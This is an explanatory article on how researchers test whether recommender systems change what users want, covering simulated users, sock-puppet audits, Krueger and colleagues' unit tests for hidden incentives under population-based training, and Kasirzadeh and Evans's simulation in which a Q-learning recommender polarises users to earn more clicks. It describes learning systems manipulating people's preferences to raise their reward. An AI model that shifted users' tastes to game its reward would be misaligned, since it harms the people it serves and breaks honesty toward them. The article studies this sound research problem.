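# Testing whether recommender systems change what users want: simulated users and sock-puppet audits

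## What it means for a recommender to change what people want

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from a collection too large to look through. It chooses, for example, the videos beside the one playing on YouTube or the posts in a social media feed. Companies train most of these systems to raise engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes and watch time. Engagement can rise because the system has become better at finding what a person already likes, or because the person has changed and now likes things that are easier to supply. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same distinction for a system scored on predicting clicks. The "auto-induced distributional shift" in its title refers to the second case, in which a system's outputs alter the data it later receives.

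Researchers have two main ways to test whether a recommender changes what people want. Some run a recommender on simulated users, which are programs whose tastes can shift in response to what it recommends. Others run sock puppets, which are fake accounts that act like users on a live platform, and record what the platform shows them.

### The chain from policy to reward

A recommendation policy is the rule by which a system picks the next items for a user, given the user's history. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) model recommendation as a series of steps. At each step $t$, the user sees a slate $s_t$, a short list of items, and chooses one of them, $x_t$. The policy $\pi$ takes all the slates and choices so far and produces the next slate. The user's preferences $u_t$ are a list of weights on an item's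 features, and the value of the item to the user at that moment is $u_t^\top x_t$. Because preferences are indexed by $t$, the same person can value the same video differently next month.

A user's preferences $u_t$ determine how much she values each item at time $t$. The system records slates and choices but not $u_t$, so preferences have to be inferred from choices. This requires a choice model, an assumed rule that turns preferences and a slate into a probability of choosing each item. In the 2022 experiments, this probability grows exponentially with the item's value to the user and is proportional to the item's share of the slate. A viewer who likes two kinds of video equally will therefore split her clicks evenly if the slate is split evenly, but if nine-tenths of the slate is one kind, nine-tenths of her clicks will go to that kind, even though her preferences have not changed.

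The whole chain runs:

policy → exposure → preference → behaviour → reward

Exposure is the content a platform shows an account, whether or not anyone watches it. Reward is the number that training increases, usually a measure of engagement. Behaviour also becomes part of the history the policy uses to pick the next slate, so the chain is a loop. As the two kinds of video show, exposure affects behaviour directly as well as through preference.

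Sock-puppet audits test how behaviour affects exposure. Researchers have a puppet account watch certain videos and record what the platform offers next. The puppet has no preferences that the recommendations could change. Simulated users do have preferences, but researchers either assume how exposure changes them or estimate it from data under other assumptions, so neither method observes a real person's preferences changing.

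Policies also differ in how many future steps count during training. Engineers train a myopic policy to maximise reward from the next response only, and a long-horizon policy to maximise the total over many steps, typically by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a cumulative reward). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters with an invented user called Bob. Bob hates conspiracy content, so showing it to him earns a reward of −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates the same content at +100. A myopic policy therefore doesn't show it to him. Over two steps the rewards cancel out, but over three or more the total is positive, so long-horizon training favours converting him. That training maximises $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, where $\theta_t$ is Bob's state of mind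 at step $t$, so the original Bob's objection counts once and the converted Bob's approval counts at every step after that.

Short horizons don't solve the problem, though. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces users' trust later, so a myopic policy will recommend it, while a policy trained over a longer horizon would learn not to. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

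### Four explanations for the same log

Suppose a log shows that a user clicks on one kind of content far more often than they did six months ago. At least four things could explain the increase.

A change in behaviour may only mean that the recommender has become better at finding and serving tastes users already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a randomised field experiment, describes a similar case. A platform ran a temporary campaign for a socially useful purpose, which changed what people did there. The recommender learned from this behaviour and shifted the feed between categories of content, and engagement stayed changed after the campaign ended. The paper argues that the recommender's adaptation explains the lasting change, based on the reallocation of the feed, conversion rates and differences between users. Engagement data alone could have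 led someone to conclude that the campaign had persuaded people.

The user's tastes may instead have changed because of something unrelated to the recommender, like a new job, a new friend or boredom, as people's tastes did long before recommenders existed.

The recommendations may also have changed the user's tastes as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues cite a finding that people rate a fake news story as more accurate after seeing it, and presumably become more interested in such stories. A policy can cause this change even if it doesn't increase the policy's reward.

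Finally, the policy may change users' tastes because doing so increases its reward, as in Bob's case. In the simulation study *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to exploit the effect of its recommendations on the simulated users' preferences.

Side effects and paying changes together make up the induced preference shift, the part of a change in preferences that the recommendations caused. "Caused" needs a comparison. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare the course that preferences take under a policy $\pi$ with the course they would take under a policy that does nothing, and say that $\pi$ influences the user if the two probability distributions differ:

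$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also compares a candidate policy with a reference policy, but measures how far apart the expected preferences end up under the two policies. It adds that the right reference depends on cultural and developmental context. A video feed has to show something, so it is not obvious what "doing nothing" would mean for one.

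Pooled data can also make users' interests appear to change when only the mix of users has changed. An outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. The average user then looks more extreme, although no individual has changed. Krueger and colleagues therefore separate a change in the user base from a change in a given user's interests. To study changes in a user's interests, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

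### When influence counts as manipulation

Not every change a recommender causes in what people want is objectionable. A recommender that gets someone interested in mathematics has changed a preference, but the person may have asked for that. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews proposals for what makes such a change manipulative and identifies four factors, namely incentive, intent, covertness and harm, each with its own difficulties.

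A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour would raise its training reward. This is the easiest of the four to analyse on paper, since one can draw the causal paths from the system's actions to its reward and check whether any pass through the user's state of mind. But a system may fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data or capacity, and a system could still behave manipulatively by accident without any incentive to do so.

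Requiring intent is meant to exclude accidental influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the product of planning for how that behaviour affects an objective, a definition that makes no claim about machine minds. There is no agreed way to measure this. One proposal they discuss is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. If it adapts in a way that keeps or increases its influence over a person, that looks like planning.

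Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of the influence. On this account, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Recommenders are probably highly covert, since few users know how their feed works. Asking users whether a recommender has changed their behaviour is an unreliable check, because people tend to say yes when an interviewer suggests that a system has done so.

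Harm is the most contested concept. One definition holds that an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it, which again requires a view of what would otherwise have happened, as well as of what "better off" means. Bob approves of his feed now that he is a conspiracy theorist, but he would have been appalled beforehand. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulative, but by that standard the mathematics tutor is manipulative too.

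The tests described in the following sections mostly aim at a narrower target, preference manipulation, which is a shift in users' preferences that a policy induces because changed users yield more reward. This definition keeps the incentive and a behavioural stand-in for intent, and leaves covertness and harm to be judged separately. The separation is sensible because an experiment can in principle determine whether the reward explains the policy's behaviour, but not whether the new preference is bad.

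### How solid is a preference?

Much of behavioural psychology disputes the assumption made so far that preferences are definite but hidden quantities. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering or choosing, instead of recalling ones they already have.

One of the studies took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants chose between two bets, one with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and the other with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 (each with some chance of a loss). Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot, so which bet they preferred depended on how they were asked. However, Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated such reversals in markets with repetition,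 feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A video feed has plenty of repetition but no such penalties.

This has two consequences for testing recommenders. First, clicks and survey answers are different ways of eliciting a preference and can disagree even when nothing has changed, so a test has to use the same method before and after, or in both of the groups it compares. Second, if the slate helps construct the preference, there may be no untouched "true preference" from which to measure a deviation. A test can still measure the difference between what people choose after living with one policy and what they choose after living with another. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues concede that their $u_t$ stands for whatever drives behaviour at the moment and is poorly suited to capturing long-term preferences.

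### Why the test has to be behavioural

A ranking model can't answer questions about its aims because it only outputs scores, and its written objective refers only to engagement. An objective such as "maximise watch time" doesn't distinguish between increasing watch time by better predicting what the viewer wants and increasing it by changing what the viewer wants.

Outsiders usually cannot inspect the system either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues observed in 2023 that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary, and that companies rarely permit research that might embarrass them. X, formerly Twitter, has since become a partial exception. PPC Land reported that the code X released in January 2026 ranks posts by the predicted probability that a user will engage with them. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (August 2026)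 describes a much larger release that includes the weights on different signals, but not the systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system themselves before publication.

That is real progress on the link from policy to exposure, for one platform. But the ranking code doesn't show how a year of using the feed changes what people want. Finding that out requires running the policy on real or simulated users and observing how they change.

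### From cooking to knives

A viewer who used to watch all kinds of cooking videos might, after six months on a new feed, watch almost nothing but videos about sharpening kitchen knives.

Perhaps she would always have enjoyed knife videos, but nobody had offered her any. We can test this by offering her the same mixed slate of videos in month one and month six. If she chooses knife videos equally often both times, her taste has not changed and the extra clicks come from extra exposure. The platform's ordinary log is poorly suited to this test because it will contain few early occasions when she could have clicked on a knife video and didn't, unless someone inserted these videos at random from the start.

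Perhaps the viewer turned to knife videos because she bought an expensive knife, rather than because of her recommendations. If so, similar viewers randomly assigned to a feed without tailored recommendations should turn to knife videos at about the same rate. The test requires groups of people because we can't observe one person over the same six months both with and without tailored recommendations.

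If the viewers with tailored feeds do move further when measured on the same fixed slate, the recommendations changed their tastes. Stopping the knife videos would then show whether the taste lasts. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) builds on psychological models in which people return to a baseline opinion after a temporary change, and a taste that fades within weeks would fit those models. The paper also models users who deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing tastes, so a missing click does not always mean a lack of interest.

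None of this shows that the policy changed her because doing so increased watch time. To show that, researchers would need to retrain the same learner in an environment where knife videos don't change tastes, then give both versions her history. If both recommend the knife videos, the change in her was a side effect. If only the original does, it probably recommends them because changing her increases watch time, especially if its recommendations reduced watch time in the early weeks and raised it later. This test is easy with simulated users, because the experimenter can switch preference change off. On YouTube, an outsider can give a sock puppet her viewing history and record how quickly knife videos fill the page, but that record would fit all four explanations.

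## Why a learning system may come to change its users

Krueger and colleagues distinguish auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), a change in the data that the system itself causes, from shifts that would happen without the system. A crash-prediction system trained on summer driving will get data from snowy roads in winter whatever it predicts, so that shift isn't ADS. If the system warns drivers and they brake in time, later data will contain fewer crashes, which is ADS that the system was built to produce.

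A recommender can change the mix of people who use it, and it can change what a given user likes. If $x$ is a user and $y$ is what that user clicks on, a change in the mix is a change in $P(x)$, called covariate shift, and a change in a user's tastes is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, called concept shift. Either shift can make clicks easier to predict. Whether a system learns to exploit these shifts depends partly on how engineers train it.

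### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. Hidden incentives are common in machine learning. For example, a classifier would score better if it memorised the answers to its test set, but engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training.

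A recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away any users who are harder to predict than others. A myopic learner gets no credit when those users leave, so the incentive stays hidden from it. A training method that compares results over a longer period may reveal the incentive, but the learner may still not act on it, perhaps because predicting who will leave is too difficult.

If a large recommender doesn't change its users, the result is hard to interpret. Its training may have hidden the incentive to change them, or it may have lacked the data to act on that incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

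### Guessing badly now to guess well later

One test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the learner guesses two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1, while the variance of $y_1$ is $\sigma^2$ when a hidden state $s$ equals 1 and zero when $s$ equals 0. Whenever the learner's guess for $y_2$ is above 0.5, $s$ becomes 0 at the next step.

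A guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on $y_2$ from 1 to about 1.25. It also fixes $y_1$ at exactly 0 on the next step, which lowers the expected squared error on $y_1$ by $\sigma^2$. A learner that always guesses this way therefore has a lower average error if $\sigma^2$ is greater than about 1/4. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this strategy because it adjusts each guess using only the current error, which on average pulls the guess for $y_2$ back towards 0. A learner fails the test to the extent that its guess for $y_2$ goes above 0.5, because it is then trading worse predictions now for easier data later.

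### A game against one's own last move

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last step and what it does now:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last step** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last step** | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating now puts the agent in the bottom row at the next step, where either action earns 1 more than it would in the top row. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 a step, while one that always defects earns −1/2.

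Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$, the weight that training gives to future rewards, to zero. An agent trained this way should defect, and defecting passes the test. Cooperation, usually the good outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, counts as failure here because it means a supposedly myopic learner is giving up reward now for reward later. A recommender does the same when it shows Bob conspiracy videos while he still hates them.

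Plain learners almost never failed either test. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT), a method that trains many copies of a learner in parallel. Every $T$ steps (the interval), PBT scores the copies, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Training within each copy is the inner loop, and selection among copies is the outer loop. PBT copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, so the outer loop can select for behaviour directly.

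With PBT, learners often failed both tests, even though the loss and reward functions were unchanged. Failure was more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner by chance. It was also more common with short intervals, which make selection more frequent. Populations in the game ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners.

### Why selection undoes myopic training

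The reward table explains much of this result. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability $p$ at every step. Its expected reward per step is

$$p-\tfrac{1}{2}p-\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{2}(p-1).$$

The first $p$ is the benefit of having cooperated on the last step, and $-\tfrac{1}{2}p$ is the penalty for cooperating now. When the inner loop evaluates an action, the previous move is already fixed, so training responds only to the penalty and pushes $p$ down. The outer loop compares whole agents by their reward, which rises with $p$, so selection favours the more cooperative agents.

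Krueger and colleagues proposed two causes and ran a control experiment for each. One is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period than the inner loop. To test this cause alone, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that adjusts the parameters to raise the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Agents then cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1, as this explanation predicts.

But PBT produced cooperation even when $T$ was 1, where the outer loop covers only one step. The proposed cause is a correlation between an agent's present policy and its present state. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, which probably puts it in the better row of the table. The paper gives an example with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, and PBT replaces another agent with a copy of it. On the next step the original defector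 earns −1/2, because its last move was to defect. A defector earns more than the cooperators for one step and then falls behind them, so defection never takes over permanently.

The control experiment for correlation used Q-learning with no outer loop and $\gamma=0$, which here means keeping an average of the reward that has followed each action. The agent chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher average. If its previous move were equally likely to be either action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move gets most of its data from the top-left and bottom-right cells, where the two moves match. In those cells, defecting earns −1/2 and cooperating earns 0. In 3 of 5 runs, the two averages stayed close together and the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

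In the full set of 30 runs, including those five, 10 failed. All 10 failures depended on an artificial start in which the agent began in the cooperative state with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner with no outer loop and no weight on the future can still behave as if it were investing, but it gives no reason to think this is common.

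### Rotating the learners

Context swapping, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues propose, rotates $N$ learners through $N$ copies of the environment and can move each learner on after every step. An agent's reward in the game then depends on the previous move of whichever agent was there before it. If that agent cooperates with probability $p'$, the newcomer's expected reward is

$$p'-\tfrac{1}{2}p-\tfrac{1}{2},$$

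which falls as $p$ rises. The newcomer still pays for its own cooperation, but the next agent gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours cooperators. As long as $N$ is larger than the interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round of selection.

Rotation reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of plain learners, and no Q-learning run with rotation produced mostly cooperative behaviour. Rotation worked less well with 10 learners and an interval of 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

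A platform could in principle do something similar by giving each version of its recommender a different group of users every day. If one version made its users easier to please, they would move to another version before the first benefited much.

### A toy news recommender

To see whether the same thing could happen in recommendation, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often users of that type visit, and an interest $W_{x,y}$ in each article type $y$. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict which article a user will click, and it chooses the article for the top position. When a user of type $x$ sees an article of type $\hat y$ there, the simulation updates both quantities:

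$$g_x \leftarrow g_x+0.03\,W_{x,\hat y},\qquad W_{x,\hat y}\leftarrow W_{x,\hat y}+0.003.$$

It then rescales that user type's interests to a fixed total length, so more interest in one topic means less in the others. The loyalty update produces covariate shift because user types who see articles they like come back more often. The interest update produces concept shift, consistent with the fake-news finding mentioned earlier.

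The experiment compared 20 learners with and without PBT, over 20 trials with matched random seeds. Every 10 steps, PBT selected learners by accuracy and copied them, without tuning any settings.

With population-based training (PBT), accuracy improved faster, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster, and interests moved further overall. After a few hundred steps, the user base had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

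This simulation assumes that every recommendation increases interest in its topic, so drift alone is not evidence of an incentive. It is more informative that changing only the training method changed the amount of drift. However, PBT also made the recommender more accurate, and a more accurate recommender might cause more drift whatever its incentives. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. PBT produced less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more drift above it. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive.

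That seems plausible to me as far as it goes, but selection in this experiment is hard to interpret.

The simulation measures each learner's accuracy on its own users, who come to differ from the users in the other copies. A learner can therefore win because its behaviour reliably makes users predictable, or because its users happened to become predictable early. The result is also sensitive to the set-up, and held as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and the user base changed faster than individual interests.

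Rotation had no significant effect on the speed or extent of drift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to this environment because its copies diverge, so the best recommendations for one copy's users may be wrong for the next copy's.

### How far ahead deployed recommenders are trained to look

A recommender trained on engagement has an incentive to change users whenever some change would make them click or watch more. Training it for rewards that arrive after the change is the most direct way to reveal this incentive. Published work shows that companies have trained recommenders this way, mostly over short periods or in limited parts of their systems.

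*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a Facebook system that decided whether to send people notifications, not what to show in their feeds. It replaced a system that predicted clicks. The new model estimated the long-term value of sending or dropping each notification, with rewards for activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification sent. A related model for people who run Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data, which is long enough for habits to form.

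In a live test, the notification model initially matched the old system, then did better as it retrained each day on data from people it had already been notifying. Gauci and colleagues attribute this to better value estimates, since a model trained on another system's data can badly misjudge actions that the other system rarely took. A gradual change in users' habits would produce a similar improvement over time.

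YouTube's system used a shorter time horizon. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained a model that credited each recommendation with rewards from the following 4–10 hours. The model could learn that one video tends to lead to an evening of viewing, but a recommendation would get almost no credit for changing a user's taste over several weeks. The model was also one of many that proposed videos to a separate ranking model, which decided what users saw.

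Of the new components Chen and colleagues report testing, a correction for showing several recommendations at once increased watch time the most, by 0.85%. The old and new versions in each live test used the same reward function, so the tests don't show what the longer horizon contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes these as tests of components rather than of a replacement for YouTube's recommender.

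Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) observed in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* that most practical recommenders were myopic, meaning they considered only the user's immediate response. Their method estimates the engagement that will follow if a user picks a given video, then combines these estimates, weighting each by how likely the user is to pick that video from the slate. In a live experiment on YouTube's homepage, this significantly increased engagement over myopic recommendations. Five years later, *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) still combined predictions of short-term behaviour to optimise for long-term satisfaction, and listed further reinforcement learning techniques as future work.

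### Reinforcement learning that doesn't look ahead

More recent papers use reinforcement learning widely, but the name no longer implies a long horizon. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that generates recommendations in roughly the way a language model generates text. For a sample of users, the system generates a group of candidate videos, and a separate reward model gives each one a score $r_i$ based on predicted clicks, likes and viewing. Training then makes a video more or less likely according to

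$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

its score relative to the rest of the group. Nothing in this formula adds up rewards over later steps. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, make the same point about OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC. In their view, this training brings the recommender into line with its reward model and doesn't optimise long-term reward.

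*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) also trains a production recommender against a reward model, and reports a 0.23% increase in the time users spent on items in a live test of about a week. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and updates itself daily using rewards based on clicks. In a ten-day test, these updates increased the click rate. Like the Q-learning agent, such a system keeps learning from people its earlier versions have influenced. But that agent failed only from a contrived starting point, so the resemblance is weak evidence about Taobao.

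Other recent systems do account for responses beyond the next one. *RecoMind* (2025) trains a recommender on a video platform to maximize the value of a whole session. In a live comparison with 40 million users, it increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% over a policy that considered only the next response. That policy ranked videos by the predicted chance that a user would save them. Because it didn't directly optimize viewing, the difference may overstate the benefit of planning. A better order of videos could also increase viewing within a session without changing anyone's tastes.

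*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) targets a much longer period, the whole relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test on Kuaishou's short-video feed, with 20% of users in the treatment group, its method increased average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper attributes these gains to stronger relationships between users and creators. If that is right, part of the gain came from changing what viewers value, although growing fond of a creator is not a worrying change.

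Matveev and colleagues propose a music recommendation method that also optimises over a session. Its discount factor is 0.9, so a like ten tracks later counts for about 35% as much as one now. The method can simulate a listener's responses to future tracks and pick the track with the highest predicted long-term return. If tastes shift within sessions in the logged data, the simulated listener could reproduce those shifts, and the method could favour tracks that cause them. The reported results come from logged data rather than a live service, so they don't show whether this would happen with real listeners.

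### A/B tests as an outer loop

Even if every model on a platform were myopic, the company would still choose between models. It usually runs an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and keeping the one with better results. This works like the outer loop in PBT, but more slowly. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system that automates much of the process, from proposing changes to a recommender to deciding whether to launch them. The paper lists nine launch reviews, from two groups of video and content feeds, of the system's proposals that had reached live testing.

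An ordinary A/B test also does the opposite of context swapping, since it normally keeps each user on the same version throughout. A version that makes people easier to please in the first week therefore benefits in the second. Choosing versions by their test results could favour such a version even if it was trained only to get the next click.

It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. Population-based training caused failures mainly in large populations with frequent selection, while a company may compare only a handful of versions over days or weeks. Many of these tests are also too short for users' tastes to change much. But companies repeat them for years, starting each test from the winner of the last.

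How a system affects its users also depends on the metric used to select it. The toy news site selected on accuracy, which doesn't fall when hard-to-predict users leave. A platform that selects on total watch time or retention scores lower whenever a user leaves, so it has less reason to favour versions that drive people away. It can still favour versions that change users' tastes, because a viewer who has come to prefer whatever the platform can supply most easily will watch more and come back more often.

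## Simulated users with hand-written rules of preference change

An A/B test shows a company which version of its recommender keeps people watching longer, but not whether their tastes changed. A researcher who writes her own simulated users can read their preferences directly. She specifies how users choose between items and how their preferences change after they see or click one. She then trains a recommender on these users, or runs an existing one, and records their preferences at every step.

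Simulated users' preferences will usually change, because the rule makes them change. To learn anything about the recommender, a researcher has to compare it with one that cannot score higher because of those changes. She can train the same learner on users whose preferences stay fixed, or let the preferences change but score the learner as if they hadn't. In most of the simulations below, researchers wrote the preference rules by hand. The next section covers rules estimated from logs.

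### Finding the incentive in a diagram

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans use a causal influence diagram to look for an incentive to tamper with users before they run any simulations. In this graph, squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for all other variables. A solid arrow means that one variable affects another, and a dashed arrow from a variable to a square means that the agent has access to that variable when it makes the decision.

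The simplest diagram of a recommender contains the state $S_t$ (the record of past recommendations and clicks), the recommendation $A_t$ and the reward $R_t$, which depends on how the record changed between $t$ and $t+1$. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this leaves something out. Imagine two students who have just joined a platform and have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One cares about politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but the first student is much more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable $\theta_t$ for the user's preferences, with an arrow to the next state. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to later preferences, since what people read affects what interests them. Together these arrows make a path:

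$$A_t\to\theta_{t+1}\to S_{t+2}\to R_{t+1}$$

When a variable lies on a path from a decision to a reward, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over it. Some of these incentives are harmless, since a recommender is supposed to affect the record of clicks, for example. But designers can't cut the arrow from preferences to the record without discarding information about how people responded to earlier recommendations, which is what makes reinforcement learning worth using here.

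The diagram has no numbers in it, so it can show that changing preferences might affect the reward but not that any particular change would raise it. If some change would, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable*. They say that a recommender *exploits* user tampering if there is at least one state where

$$\pi(s_t)\neq\pi'(s_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy it learned, and $\pi'$ is the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This is the retraining test from the knife-video example, which researchers can run in a simulation but not on YouTube.

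The second definition is probably too broad. Suppose that right-wing posts strengthen a left-wing user's taste for left-wing posts, and that a myopic recommender happens to have shown her several right-wing posts. It has learned from other users that people with this history tend to click on left-wing posts, so it recommends one. If it had trained on users with fixed tastes, the same history would lead to different predictions, and it might recommend a centrist post. Because the two policies differ, the recommender counts as exploiting user tampering even though it considers only the next click. Stronger evidence would be a recommender giving up clicks now and recovering them later only because the user has changed.

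### A news feed with three sources

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation in which this could happen. A recommender shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user consists of three click probabilities, one for each source in that order. The five users in training were:

| User | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
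| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each click earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end of the episode counts for almost as much as one at the start. The recommender observes only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked, not the probabilities.

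Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, which averages 1.055. Seeing left-wing posts raises right-wing users' probability of clicking on right-wing posts in the same way, and the centrist's preferences never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the probabilities at 0.75 because it seemed unrealistic for anyone to click on every post from their own side.

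Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. Large platforms would need a version with a neural network. They used the basic version because it provably converges to the best policy. A neural network might settle on a decent policy that doesn't tamper with users' preferences, which would leave open whether the best policy does.

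They then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing posts for about the first quarter of the episode, which helped it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users initially clicked on only one in ten of them. For most of the second half, it showed left-wing posts. With right-wing users, the pattern was the same with left and right swapped. The same three phases appeared with users who weren't in the training set, and repeated training runs produced much the same policy.

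Only the centrist had no polarising phase. The recommender showed this user posts roughly in proportion to the initial click probabilities. This is a useful partial control because the recommender couldn't change the centrist's preferences, but the centrist also started with different tastes. A cleaner test would be to set the polarisation factor to 1, retrain, and see whether the right-wing phase also disappears for left-wing users. I expect it would, since there is little other reason to show so many posts that a user mostly ignores.

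### What a right-wing post is worth

We can calculate from the simulation's numbers whether tampering increases clicks, and by how much. If the recommender has already identified the strong left user, showing her thirty left-wing posts would get $30\times0.4=12$ clicks on average.

Starting with a right-wing post instead lowers expected clicks on the first post by 0.3, because she clicks on it with probability 0.1 rather than 0.4. It also raises her probability of clicking on each later left-wing post by $0.4\times0.055=0.022$, so the recommender recovers the loss after about 14 left-wing posts. A myopic recommender would never show the right-wing post first, because it ignores later clicks.

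If the recommender shows $n$ right-wing posts first and left-wing posts from then on, the expected number of clicks is about

$$0.1n+(30-n)\times\min(0.4\times1.055^n,\ 0.75),$$

using the average factor and ignoring the slight discount.

| Right-wing posts first | Probability of clicking on a left-wing post afterwards | Expected clicks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 13.3 |
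| 8 | 0.61 | 14.3 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 14.8 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 13.4 |

Under the actual rule, eight right-wing posts raise the probability only to 0.61, for a total of 14.3 clicks. If they were enough to reach the cap, the total would be $8\times0.1+22\times0.75=17.3$. The best choice is 11 right-wing posts, which gets about 23% more clicks than showing none. The formal rule in the paper's appendix caps the probability at 1.0 rather than 0.75, which would raise the best total only to 14.9.

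In practice the recommender must first learn who the user is. If that takes eight posts, the best plan for the remaining 22 is to show seven right-wing posts followed by 15 left-wing ones. The trained recommender did nearly the same, spending a quarter of an episode on right-wing posts and half on left-wing ones, so its strange sequence is close to optimal under this rule. But the best plan gets 9.4 clicks from those 22 posts, only slightly more than the 8.8 from showing left-wing posts alone.

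Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude baseline policy, which picks sources at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks to whichever has the best average so far. It earned rewards similar to the learner's, which is consistent with such a small gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner kept converging on tampering even though a policy without it would have done about as well.

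However, the baseline benefits from polarisation too. About a third of its first ten posts are right-wing, which is enough to raise the strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.40 to about 0.48. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the baseline may polarise users a little by chance. Measuring how much reward comes from polarisation would require comparing the learned policy with a policy that gets no benefit from it.

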